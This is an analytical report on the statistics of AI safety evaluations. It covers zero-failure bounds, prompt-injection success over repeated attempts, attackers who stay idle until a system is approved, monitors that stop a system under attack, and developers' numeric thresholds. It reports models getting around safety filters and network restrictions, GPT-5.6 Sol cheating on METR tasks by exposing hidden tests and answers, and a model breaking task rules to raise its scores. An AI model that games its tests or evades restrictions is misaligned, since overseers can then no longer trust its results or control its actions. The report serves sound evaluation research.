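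Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model declined all 300 election-related requests that broke the company's rules. If the trials are independent, the rule of three rules out a harmful-answer rate above about 1% on such requests. The number of trials is unclear. The same table gives a refusal rate of 0.17% on 300 harmless requests, which equals about half a request, so Anthropic probably ran each one at least twice. If two runs of each harmful request gave 600 independent answers, the bound would be 0.5%. If the model always treats the same request the same way, the second run adds no information and the bound stays at 1%.

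### How often a flawed model gets a clean result

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how often a model with a known rate of harmful answers would give none in a test. A model with a true rate of one in 1,000 would give no harmful answers to a public set of 313 prompts 73.1% of the time. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes 2,995 prompts, more than the 2,100 in the largest of the eight test sets Kaur reviewed. Zero harmful answers in 2,100 prompts gives an upper bound of 0.14% on the true rate.

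| True rate of harmful answers | No harmful answer in 250 prompts | 520 | 2,100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A model whose true rate of harmful answers is exactly at the bound has only a 5% chance of getting through *n* prompts without one. So 300 harmless answers can't rule out a model with a 95% chance of giving a harmful answer to at least one of the next 300 requests of the same kind. That is the worst case the result allows, but under Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a system about which nothing else is known, the chance is about one half.

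At a rate of 0.14%, a million harmful requests would produce about 1,400 harmful answers. But most requests to a chatbot are harmless. If one in 1,000 is harmful, a million requests of all kinds would produce one or two harmful answers. A developer therefore can't estimate the number of incidents from a test result without knowing how many harmful requests the model gets.

When Anthropic monitored its staff's real work with Opus 5, it detected fewer than 0.01% of outputs in which the model tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions or, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately. That could still mean almost 100 such outputs per million. Anthropic says the model was trying to complete the user's task in these cases and had no goal of its own.

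A much stronger claim would be that a model has at most a 5% chance of giving even one harmful answer to a million harmful requests. Its rate of harmful answers would have to be below about one in 19 million, and showing this would take about 58 million trials without a harmful answer.

### How far a clean result should change a belief

Kaur also considers someone who is unsure whether a model gives harmful answers at a rate *p* or at half that rate. A clean result on *n* prompts is more likely from the safer model, by a factor of

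[(1 − *p*/2) / (1 − *p*)]^*n*, or about e^(*np*/2) when *p* is small.

For 520 prompts and a *p* of 1%, the factor is 13.7, so someone who thought both rates equally likely before the test should now favour the lower one by about 14 to 1. For a *p* of 0.1%, the factor is only 1.3, and the probability of the lower rate rises from 50% to 56%.

The table gives the number of clean prompts needed to reach a chosen factor.

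| Shift towards the safer model | *p* = 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| 10 times | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| 100 times | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The right factor depends on how bad each mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and both failure rates seem equally likely before testing, the evidence has to shift the odds by a factor of 100 to justify release.

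Kaur's two theorems show that a test of feasible size can provide the required shift if the harm occurs above a certain rate, and that the developer can calculate that size beforehand. For rarer harms, no feasible test can provide the shift by finding no failures. If testers can run at most 100,000 prompts and want at least a twofold shift, the threshold rate is about 1.4 in 100,000.

Both theorems assume a fixed grading rule, roughly independent trials and a firm cap on the number of prompts. The threshold in the second theorem depends on the cap, and raising the cap to a million lowers the threshold to 1.4 in a million. An automated test can send a million prompts, but writing a million that aren't variations on a few thousand is much harder.

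Variations matter because a model tends to treat similar prompts alike. Statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as

*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*],

where *m* is the number of prompts in each group of similar ones and *ρ* is the correlation within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts are worth about 274.

Anthropic's longer election test for Opus 5 has 12 scenarios, each run ten times with different simulated users. The model responded appropriately in 91% of the 120 conversations. If it had done so in all 120, and the conversations were independent, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be 2.5%. If all ten runs of a scenario always had the same result, the test would have only 12 independent trials, and the bound would be 22%.

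Published results often omit the information needed for this correction. For Claude 2, an older model, Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported harmful behaviour on four prompts. Kaur points out that Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per answer. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result with exact numbers of both harmful answers and trials.

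Kaur is more favourable to such tests than many critics, and argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 prompts and a *p* of 1%, a clean result is 1.4 times as strong. But a model with a 1% failure rate would fail about five times in 520 prompts, so both results favour the safer model. No number of clean trials can prove that a model is unable to give a harmful answer. A clean test therefore can't cancel out a serious failure, since one reproducible harmful answer shows that the model can produce it.

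Skilled human testers can provide much more evidence per trial. Suppose a team that searches for harmful answers succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team finds none, the odds that the model is acceptable rise by a factor of nine, the same increase as from about 4,400 clean prompts at a *p* of one in 1,000. But if the team also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.5. These are Kaur's illustrative numbers. A developer needs to know both success rates to interpret a failed search. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build models known to have a dangerous capability and could use them to measure the success rate against unsafe models, but that almost none report it. The whole search counts as one trial, even if it includes 100 prompts, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones.

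### One success is enough for an attacker

A person who wants a harmful answer can keep asking. If a request works on 1% of independent tries, the formula for the at-least-one rule gives a 9.6% chance that it works at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.99^10) and a 63% chance in 100. The attacker needs only one success, so the developer faces an all-must-pass rule.

Developers have published the most detailed figures of this kind for prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 includes results from the security firm Gray Swan, which measured attackers' success after one, ten and 100 attempts. Attackers had a 9.6% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts when the model used extended thinking (reasoning at length before it acts) and a 14.4% chance when it didn't.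 For Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a 4.7% chance after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100.

The next table compares these figures for Opus 4.5 with several from 2026. The computer-use result for Opus 4.6 comes from VentureBeat, and the coding results for Opus 4.8 come from its system card. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives the figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The last column shows what the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate. The tests differ, so the table isn't a ranking of the models.

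| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts | At least one success | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, tool use | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, tool use | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, general test | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.8, coding, no safeguards | 7.03% | 200 | 57.5% | over 99.9% |
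| Opus 4.8, coding, with safeguards | 2.09% | 200 | 37.5% | 99% |

The formula overestimates every result because it assumes the same chance of success in every scenario. In the coding test, the attacker succeeded in 23 of the 40 scenarios (57.5%) and failed 200 times in each of the other 17. This attacker learned from its failures, so it should have done better than the formula predicts. It did worse, so the differences between scenarios must be large. A model's weaknesses, like an agent's failures, cluster in particular tasks.

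The success rate on a single attempt is a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can do. In the coding test, single attempts succeeded three times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Opus 4.7 (7.03% against 2.34%, with thinking on and no safeguards). After 200 attempts, the attacker had succeeded in 23 scenarios against Opus 4.8 and 24 against Opus 4.7. Safeguards cut the single-attempt rate for Opus 4.8 by 70%, but they cut the 200-attempt rate by only about a third.

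Few developers publish such figures. In a June 2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported success over repeated attempts, OpenAI gave a single score, and neither Google nor Meta showed how success grows with the number of attempts. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol come from Anthropic's card for Opus 5. Opus 5's rate was 2.0% after 15 attempts.

Newer models have also had zero failures in these tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario counts as one trial, up to 2.3% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable. Zero failures in one setting may also be weak evidence about another. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test, though it did badly in the computer-use test in the table.

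Willison (2026), a software developer, discusses a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts at prompt injection failed. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.05%. That bound applies only to similar attempts. Willison still advises against using an agent where an attack could cause irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might succeed.

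### A grader that is wrong 1% of the time

Suppose a grader wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful. A model that never gives a harmful answer would then get through 300 prompts with no answers flagged only 4.9% of the time. On 1,000 prompts, a model with a true rate of one harmful answer in 1,000 would have about eleven answers flagged, ten of them false alarms. Developers can remove most of these false alarms by having people reread the flagged answers.

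If the grader instead misses 1% of harmful answers, the bound after 300 clean trials rises only from 0.99% to 1.00%. The tester divides the bound by the share of harmful answers that the grader catches, so the bound doubles if the grader catches only half. In Claw-Eval, a language model missed 12 of 27 safety violations. With that miss rate, finding zero harmful answers in 2,100 would support a bound of 0.26% instead of 0.14%.

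To estimate how often the grader misses harmful answers, a tester can mix known harmful answers in with the ones it grades. If the grader catches all 59 out of 59, it probably misses fewer than 5% of answers like those. Rereading flagged answers doesn't reveal misses, and after a clean result there are none to reread.

The grading rule also determines what the failure rate means. A stricter grader that counts borderline answers as failures will record more failures, so a test of ordinary size may be large enough. Kaur recommends more sensitive detection for this reason. But the resulting bound is on the rate of borderline answers, so a developer needs a further argument to show how rare truly dangerous answers are.

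### Prompts that don't represent use

A bound from a test set applies to requests like those in the set. Kaur compared two public sets with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. By two measures of similarity, the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real requests. This is weak evidence against the sets, because they were meant to resemble attacks rather than ordinary questions. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with, and thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the test sets.

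A model may also have learned to decline particular wordings without becoming safer in general. Kaur therefore recommends that developers report how consistently a model responds to reworded requests and how it handles unfamiliar kinds of attack. Anthropic similarly says that fixed sets of known prompt injection attacks can give a false sense of security. It also considers Gray Swan's older set less informative now because those attacks were collected against earlier models.

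In 2026, Anthropic and Gray Swan paid expert attackers for successful prompt injections during a one-week contest with 12 scenarios. Because the attackers could adapt to the model's responses, the contest imitated real attacks better than a fixed set of attacks would, but it covered only what those people found in a week.

### Attackers who wait for approval

An attacker can also leave a system alone until it has been tested and approved, so the test results are the same as they would be without an attack. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) studies this strategy for an attacker who can interfere with the system's inputs, for example by altering what a tool returns. Car makers used the same trick with software that reduced emissions only during official tests.

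Suppose a task goes wrong with probability *v* under attack and *p* otherwise, and a test approves an unattacked system with probability *c*. If approval permits *H* further tasks without inspection, the attacker causes on average

*H*(*v* − *p*)*c*

additional violations. With 10,000 tasks, a *v* of 50%, a *p* of zero and a *c* of 95%, that is 4,750. A longer or stricter test doesn't reduce this number unless it also approves fewer good systems. The result assumes that the attacker can tell when approval has happened and keeps access afterwards, and that nobody can withdraw the approval.

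Singh tested an agent that handles simulated bank tasks. The agent passed all 48 assessments. After each one, Singh compared four further tasks with and without an attack. There were 96 violations in 192 attacked tasks and none in 191 tasks without an attack. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini, an old model, so newer ones may well resist more of these attacks. But passing the assessment didn't protect the agent, and that finding should carry over to newer models.

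The attacker may not need to be told about the approval. In another experiment, a language model playing the attacker saw only a signal of whether the assessment was still running, and the signal was right 80% of the time. The model's average estimate of the probability that the assessment had ended was 0.07 during the assessment and 0.74 afterwards. It caused 2.07 violations per run, compared with 1.41 when the signal was random. The evidence for this increase is weaker than for the bank tasks. Under the least favourable treatment of runs with missing results, the confidence interval includes no increase.

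An assessment can still establish how often the system fails while testers are watching, but a precise claim takes many trials. In one of Singh's robot tasks, violations occur in 45% of episodes even without an attack. Ruling out a rate one percentage point higher would take about 23,000 episodes, and the planned test had 40. An assessor can also name the tasks and conditions that the evidence covers, and make approval depend on limits to outsiders' access or on monitoring that can lead to approval being withdrawn.

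Singh's monitor compares the violations so far with what an agreed normal rate and a range of higher rates would produce. It permanently stops the system when the higher rates fit the record much better than the normal rate does. When an attacker knew the monitor's rule and current reading, the monitor reduced violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 planned tasks. It stopped 45 of 48 attacked runs and none of 48 unattacked ones.

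Much of this reduction came from stopping early. The attacked runs completed only 12.21 tasks on average. At the unmonitored rate of one violation every two tasks, that many tasks would have produced about 6.1 violations, so stopping early accounts for roughly 5.9 of the 8.2 avoided violations. The rest came from a lower violation rate while the system was running. The monitor can react only after some violations have occurred, so it suits reversible harms much better than a single catastrophic one.

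### Ten failures at each of four steps

An agent may fail a dangerous task with several steps every time, even though it can do parts of it. Testers can therefore split the task into milestones and run the agent a few times from a prepared position before each one. In 2024, researchers led by Mary Phuong did this with two of Google's early Gemini models. On one task with four milestones, both models failed all ten runs at every milestone.

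*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what such a record shows about an agent that keeps trying. It counts each try at a single milestone as one attempt and requires 97.5% confidence that the agent's chance of completing the whole task is at most 1%. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the 40 failed runs support this limit for 169 attempts using a simple formula, or 185 using a computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, they support it for only ten attempts.

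Forty failures, ten at each of four milestones, are compatible with a success rate of 8.8% at every milestone. At that rate, an agent that must pass all four in a row has about a 1 in 17,000 chance of success (0.088⁴) each time it starts. An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total, so with 169 attempts it would complete the task more than 99.9% of the time.

If the assumptions hold, testing the milestones separately can rule out a success rate of one in 17,000 with 40 failed runs, whereas running the whole task would take about 61,000. But multiplying the probabilities is valid only if no shared factor helps the agent at every step. Suppose that one time in 20 the agent happens on a plan that gets it through all four milestones. There would still be a 13% chance (0.95^40) that all 40 separate test runs would fail, even though each full try at the task would have a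 5% chance of success.

The prepared positions may also differ from those an agent reaches on its own. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues assume that the agent's chance at each milestone is never higher in use than in the test, whatever has happened before, but their method doesn't check this. They cite earlier research in which estimates from milestones could be too low. The agent might also find a route that skips a milestone, or get better with practice.

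If a developer accepts these assumptions, the number of tests needed depends mainly on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. Suppose the agent may make a million attempts at a task with four milestones, and the developer wants the chance that it ever completes the task to be at most one in 10,000. That takes about 1,200 failed test runs if each failure sends the agent back to the start, and about 16 million if it keeps its progress. When the agent's progress is saved only at some points, the developer should focus the tests on the long stretches between them, where the agent must pass several milestones in a row. With enough attempts, the agent will almost certainly get through the short stretches, so failures there are weak evidence about the whole task. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that the most efficient plan for very rare successes divides the tests equally among the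 milestones in the stretches that remain hard. The developer has to choose the milestones and the number of runs before seeing any results.

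## Numeric thresholds in AI developers' policies and AI law

The strictest rule for testing brakes or refusals is that every run must pass. But when a tester looks for a dangerous capability, such as breaking into a company's network, a success is the bad result, so the strictest rule is to treat a single success as a warning, however many attempts failed.

### Three successes in ten attacks

In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a result of this kind in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Anthropic's model attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed it.

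Under the at-least-one rule, the model counts as able to complete the attack. Under an average rule with a limit of 50%, it doesn't, because it succeeded in only 30% of attempts. If the tester averages steps instead of whole attacks, the model exceeds the same limit, since it completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. (The seven failed attempts must have reached about step 18 on average.) The model falls far short under the all-must-pass rule. A model with a 30% success rate would complete all ten attacks about six times in a million.

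The at-least-one rule fits an attacker who can try again and can tell when an attack has worked. With a 30% success rate, five independent attempts give an 83% chance of at least one takeover. However, AISI's network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model. On a well-defended network, the first failed attempt might alert the defenders and prevent further attempts. AISI therefore limits its conclusion to small, weakly defended systems that the attacker already has access to.

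The rule is cautious only if the tester makes enough attempts. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts has about a 35% chance of failing ten in a row. The result also depends on the budget for each attempt. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, and the model's performance was still rising with more tokens at that limit. A larger budget could therefore turn a clean result into a warning for the same model.

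In later tests by AISI, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts. The rise from three to six is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally good versions with nine successes between them would split them at least that unevenly 37% of the time. The new version also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts, and this is better evidence of improvement.

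### xAI's two limits

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, is one of the few companies to have published numbers that a model had to meet before release. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) set two. The model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry, and it had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) kept both limits that December.

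xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, no longer has numeric thresholds. xAI now compares each risk with "risk tiers", adds safety margins and makes "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The published text gives no values for the tiers.

xAI had built its set of queries with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, but it didn't explain why the limit was one in 20 and not one in ten or one in 100. It also left out the number of queries and the confidence level. Suppose the set had 200 restricted queries. If xAI compared the observed share with the limit, nine answered queries would pass, and a model with a true rate of exactly 5% would pass 45% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate was below 5%, the model could answer at most four.

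The limit also covered only restricted queries, and xAI had set none for agents. In April 2026, while the limit was still in force, xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) gave violation rates of 0 to 2% for harmful chat requests, including attempts to get around the safeguards. On AgentHarm, which tests whether a model carries out harmful tasks as an agent, the rate was 30%, six times the limit for restricted queries.

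The LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* calls the two limits "near-meaningless" because meeting them provides little evidence of safety. It also reports that xAI said the MASK results for Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model, raised no serious concerns because few people would use it as a general assistant. The results were apparently over the limit, which had no exception for programming models. The criticism is fair, but it was possible only because xAI had published a number.

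An outsider can no longer do this. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), from August, places the model below the framework's "safety thresholds" on dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses), but the June framework it cites gives no values for those thresholds. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems. In 2025, Anthropic set its own threshold on a version of the same test at 22.1%, the average score of human experts. The two companies may have scored the test differently, but a gap this large suggests that they also used very different thresholds.

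xAI has also changed how it grades MASK. It reports that Grok 4.6 was dishonest in 1.9% of cases, but it no longer counts a false statement as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. This result therefore can't be compared with the old limit of 50%.

### Anthropic's cut-offs: the average run or the best

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards for more dangerous capabilities, set out in numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic's 2025 system cards listed many tests with numeric cut-offs. Most were "rule-out" cut-offs, where a score below it meant the model lacked the capability and a score above it called for a closer look.

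The table gives examples from the cards for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

| Test and model | Cut-off | How Anthropic counted runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology task 1, Opus 4 | Under 50% rules out ASL-3, over 80% rules it in | Best of five | 83% |
| Hard software problems, Opus 4.5 | More than 50% of 45 problems | Average of ten trials | 21 of 45 |
| Improving a weaker model's play in a text-based task, Opus 4.5 | 0.9 | Best run | 0.975 (average below 0.9) |
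| Speeding up a piece of code, Opus 4.5 | 100 times faster | Best run reported | 252 times (average also above 100) |
| AI research tasks, Opus 4.5 | 0.6 | Weighted average over tasks | 0.604 |

How repeated tries are counted can matter as much as the cut-off. Suppose a test consists of equally hard pass-fail questions and a model gets five independent tries at each. To solve 80% of them at least once, it needs a success rate of only 28% per try, and to solve 50%, only 13%. A best-of-five limit of 80% is far easier to reach than an average limit of 80%, which makes it the more cautious choice for a dangerous capability.

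Anthropic sometimes used the average score rather than the best run. On a set of questions about unusual biological engineering, Opus 4 scored 0.45 on average and 0.81 when only the best of 30 answers to each question counted. Anthropic preferred the average because a would-be attacker couldn't tell which of the 30 answers was right. This is a good reason, but it applies less to an attacker with a laboratory, who could try several answers and see which one works.

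A test of virus DNA design applied the at-least-one rule to targets instead of runs. Models tried to design fragments of ten dangerous pathogens that would slip past the screening used by DNA suppliers. Success with a single pathogen would have reached the threshold. The models could design fragments that assembled properly or evaded screening, but none that did both.

Many of these cut-offs came from Anthropic's analysis of possible attacks or from outside experts. In one trial, groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days planning how to acquire a biological weapon, some with Claude's help and some with only the internet. Anthropic considered the risk acceptable if people with the model scored at most 2.8 times as high as the others, and significantly increased if they scored five times as high. Setting two limits with an inconclusive range between them is sensible, and resembles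 the two failure rates that Truett recommended.

With Opus 4, the ratio was 2.53, just inside the acceptable range. The average scores were 63% and 25%, each plus or minus 13 points. If the 13 points are the standard deviation among participants and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from roughly 1.7 to 3.7, so the true ratio could well have been above 2.8. Anthropic didn't treat the result as a pass, because it judged 2.53 too close to the limit to rule out ASL-3.

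In a later trial with Opus 4.5, experts in biology wrote a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Before the trial, Anthropic had named two warning signs, which were an average score more than twice that of people without the model, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18. Participants with the model scored 1.97 times as high on average as those without it, and averaged 5.8 critical failures.

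A working protocol probably needs zero critical failures, so the real task requires passing all 18 critical points. If each point failed independently 25% of the time, the rate at the warning limit, only one protocol in 177 would have no critical failure. At the observed rate, about one in 1,100 would. The most skilled participants would do better than this suggests, because failures cluster in weaker protocols. Still, Anthropic is right to call the limit conservative.

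### Passing 0.6 by 0.004

In the last row of the table, Anthropic had set 0.6 as the score below which a model could not do the job of an entry-level researcher. Opus 4 scored 0.355 in May 2025, according to *Claude 4*, a summary of its system card. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, scored higher, at 0.440. Six months after Opus 4, Opus 4.5 scored 0.604, just above the threshold.

Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.5 still couldn't replace such a researcher. It pointed out that the tests consist of short tasks, whereas a researcher's job requires sustained work over much longer periods. It also relied on a survey of 18 employees, most of them among the heaviest users of its programming tool. None thought the model could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job. The median employee reported being twice as productive as normal, below Anthropic's limit of three times.

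This didn't break Anthropic's rule, because Anthropic had promised only closer scrutiny above 0.6. But the decision now depended on the opinions of the developer's employees instead of a test that anyone with the same tasks could repeat. The employees know the job better than any outside tester, but they also have an interest in the release.

### Thresholds in words

Anthropic has since moved further from numeric cut-offs. *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the Mythos Preview system card, describes the policy's third version, adopted in February 2026, as putting less weight on rule-in and rule-out limits and more on an overall assessment of risk. The company's later standard for AI research is a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress. In July 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration" and was not close to replacing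 the company's researchers.

No test directly measures a twofold speedup in progress. Someone has to estimate how fast progress would have been without the model, and a productivity survey alone isn't enough for that estimate. If a model doubles the speed of half of a laboratory's work and leaves the other half unchanged, because researchers still have to wait for experiments to finish, the laboratory's work as a whole goes only 1.33 times as fast. Even if the first half took no time, the laboratory would only just reach a factor of two.

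Other developers also describe their thresholds mainly in words. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such policies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" biological capability if it can give people with basic training meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. One of the framework's few numbers is for AI that improves itself, where one sign of the "Critical" level is producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's framework sets "critical capability levels", such as the ability to give attackers enough help to add severe expected harm.

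In each case, company staff choose the tests, interpret the results and recommend a decision to the company's leaders. An outside tester may contribute evidence but has no veto.

### From hours to minutes with the same model

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures capability with a "time horizon". It times people on software tasks, runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's success rate from how long a task takes people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the model succeeds half the time. On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% time horizon of 27 minutes.

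METR uses a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls as the logarithm of task length rises. The two published points are enough to calculate what it predicts at other success levels:

| Success rate per run | Time horizon of Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 13% (an even chance of at least one success in five runs) | 125 hours |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 87% (an even chance of success in all five runs) | 11 minutes |
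| 95% | 2 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds |

The top row and the last two rows extend the curve far beyond the published points, so they illustrate the method more than they describe the model. The five-run figures also assume that the curve reflects chance in each run. Because an agent's failures tend to cluster in particular tasks, the true five-run horizons would lie closer to the 50% figure. "Almost five hours" and "under half an hour" are both correct for the same results, at different success levels. An employer who wants to delegate work needs the figure for a high success level, while someone worried about an attacker who can retry needs the figure for a low one.

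The way a tester scores cheating can have an even larger effect. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

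| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Leaving the cheating out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, and the upper end of the interval is more than five working years. Counting cheating as failure can hide a capability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do, though finding a hole in the test environment is itself a worrying skill.

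Anthropic had a similar problem with two versions of its code-speed test. The test software repeatedly prompted the model to look for further improvements, and the model often broke the task's rules to get them. The grader didn't reject results obtained this way, so the scores reflected both the model's skill and its tendency to break rules. Anthropic stopped treating those two versions as reliable.

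METR didn't consider any of its three values robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's "Critical" level for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend. The conclusion is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the measurement. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, and warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

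### What the law asks for

Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to be tested against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. These duties were due to apply in 2026 but have been postponed to December 2027.

The words "prior defined" mean that a developer may not pick the limit after seeing the results. They serve the same purpose as the end point that Judge Wolin required for retests of medicines. But the Act doesn't specify any values, number of trials or confidence level. One maker of recruitment software could aim for 90% correct decisions and another for 99%, and each could argue that its figure was appropriate. Each could also test its software on 50 applicants or on 50,000. CEN, the body behind the European concrete standard, is helping to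 write technical standards for the Act that may narrow these choices.

General-purpose models such as GPT or Claude come under a different part of the Act. Their developers can follow a voluntary code of practice, which asks them to define their own risk tiers in measurable terms and decide which are acceptable. METR has published a template with sample wording that developers can change. Its unacceptable tier for cyberattacks covers models that can carry out attacks of the sophistication and scale typical of a state, at no more than the cost of hiring people to do it. A developer could measure the cost, but would still need to decide which attacks are typical of a state and how often the model has to succeed. xAI's 2026 framework follows the code's terminology and structure but does not publish a limit.

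In the United States, NIST published voluntary draft guidance in January 2026 on how to choose, run and report automated benchmark tests of language models. The guidance sets no passing score. A related NIST report from the same year distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. This distinction affects any threshold because regulators usually care about the second figure, which is less certain.

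### An authority picks the number

Levy and Perl, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, proposed a two-stage certification process to fill the gap in *Bounding the Black Box* (April 2026). A public authority first sets an acceptable failure rate, *δ*, and the range of conditions the system must handle, *ε*. The developer then has to show by testing that the failure rate in those conditions is no higher than *δ*.

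The division has a clear advantage over current practice. How many failures society should tolerate is a question of values, and the company that has to pass the test shouldn't decide it. Anyone could also repeat the test against the same two published numbers, and the developer would have to repeat it after a major update. Levy and Perl take aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours as their model. They note that no major jurisdiction has set such a limit for AI.

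For the second stage, they use a method called RoMA. Take a picture in which a car's vision system correctly detects a pedestrian. RoMA makes many slightly altered copies, for example with glare or sensor noise. For each copy, it records how confident the system is in the most likely wrong answer. If these values follow a bell curve, or do so after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often the wrong answer would cross a set level. A second method, gRoMA, repeats this for *n* pictures, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error:

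upper bound = average failure probability + √(ln(1/*α*) / 2*n*).

Here 1 − *α* is the confidence level. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which is very cautious because it holds whatever the distribution of the results. Levy and Perl call such bounds "notoriously conservative" and acknowledge that using them could force developers to retrain or abandon models that are safe enough.

The next table shows how many pictures are needed for 99% confidence in the best possible case, when the average failure probability is zero. For comparison, it also gives the number of independent trials an ordinary zero-failure test needs for the same confidence.

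| Failure rate to rule out | Pictures needed with Hoeffding's inequality | Trials in a zero-failure test |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 922 | 90 |
| 1% | 23,026 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2.3 million | 4,603 |
| One in a billion | 2.3 billion billion | 4.6 billion |

Making the limit ten times stricter takes 100 times as many pictures with Hoeffding's inequality, but only ten times as many trials in a zero-failure test. Levy and Perl illustrate their method with an automatic braking system and a limit of one failure per billion hours. Even testing a million pictures a second, a developer would need about 73,000 years to show that the system meets that limit. Methods that account for how little the results vary would need far fewer pictures. Levy and Perl list better statistical bounds as future work.

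Another difficulty is that the limit is per hour, but the method gives a rate per altered picture. If the camera takes ten pictures a second and a single error counts as a failure, the limit per picture is about three in 100 trillion. In reality, one wrong picture rarely causes a crash, and errors in successive pictures tend to occur together, so someone would have to work out how errors in pictures lead to failures on the road.

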